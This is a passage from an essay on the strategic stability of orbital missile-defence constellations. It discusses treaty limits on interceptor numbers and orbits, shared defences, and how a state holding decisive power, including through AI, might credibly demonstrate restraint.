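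**Agreed limits.** A treaty could hold the constellation near the level that Kent and Thaler thought harmless. About 1,400 satellites would allow one shot at each of four North Korean Hwasong-18 missiles, or at each of only five or six Chinese missiles launched from Hami. If the builder broke the limit and launched 3,000 interceptors a year, it would reach 5,000 in about 14 months. The treaty would also have to limit stored interceptors, because the builder could otherwise stockpile them on the ground and launch them faster.

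States could also limit where the satellites go. Orbits that reach only 43 degrees north would cover North Korea but leave nearly all of Russia's missiles out of reach, and any state with a radar could check the orbits. Moving a satellite to an orbit that reached 51 degrees would take a velocity change of about 1 km per second, a large and visible manoeuvre. The limit would reassure Russia but not China, because the same orbits pass over Hami.

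**Shared defences.** Reagan offered to share his shield's technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. The idea briefly revived in June 1992, when the American and Russian presidents issued a joint statement on a Global Protection System (cited in *Strategic Defenses*, 2019), but the talks that followed lapsed. Partners would need to know enough about a shared system's sensors and software to trust it, and that knowledge would also help them defeat it. Sharing warning data is easier, since it can expose false alarms without revealing how an interceptor works.

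*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing for a prize that only the winner enjoys. If a catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, its size does not affect when either player moves. Sharing the prize does slow the race, which gives a theoretical case for sharing. Tan developed the model for AI but names the weaponisation of space as a plausible application. It fits the race to deploy a shield better than the decision to launch a nuclear strike, because a state that refrains from striking may avoid the catastrophe altogether.

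The builder could try to prove that it would not use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it gained decisive power through AI. Ordinary reassurances are weak, because a state planning to dominate others would make them too. Spending money to look peaceful also fails, because an aggressive state has even more to gain by avoiding an early attack and would spend the money too. A promise becomes credible only if the state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from dominance. Patell and Guest add that a country's intentions can change when its leaders change or when it gains power.

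They propose layers of smaller measures, including diplomacy, written rules for military AI and a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat lasting more than a week, which would exclude a disarming strike that is over in less than a day.

Their more speculative ideas are meant to reduce what the builder gains by breaking its word. It could house many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. Or it could build "active shields", weapons that work only in response to aggression. The owner of an orbital shield could strike first and then use the shield to stop retaliation, so the interceptors would have to detect that their owner had started the war and hold fire. The owner would have every reason to make the system misjudge who attacked first. It could also replace the software or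 launch satellites without the restriction, so a rival would be unwise to stake its survival on such a safeguard.

Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would be very hard if the rival were certain it faced domination. They think it becomes more practical when the rival doubts that dominance is possible, that the builder will achieve it, or that the builder wants it. Restraint might also be needed only until the rival catches up, which takes about six years in the builder's best case above.

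The rival can help reduce the incentive to strike first by keeping more submarines at sea and fielding more mobile launchers, which would leave it a larger force after any attack. That would weaken both the builder's temptation to attack and the rival's need to launch on warning. Kent and his colleagues found that the types of weapons and the way a state bases them affect stability more than their number, and that cutting arsenals without improving their basing could reduce stability. The larger surviving force would also overwhelm the shield, but a builder that wanted protection only from small attacks would have good reason to accept that.
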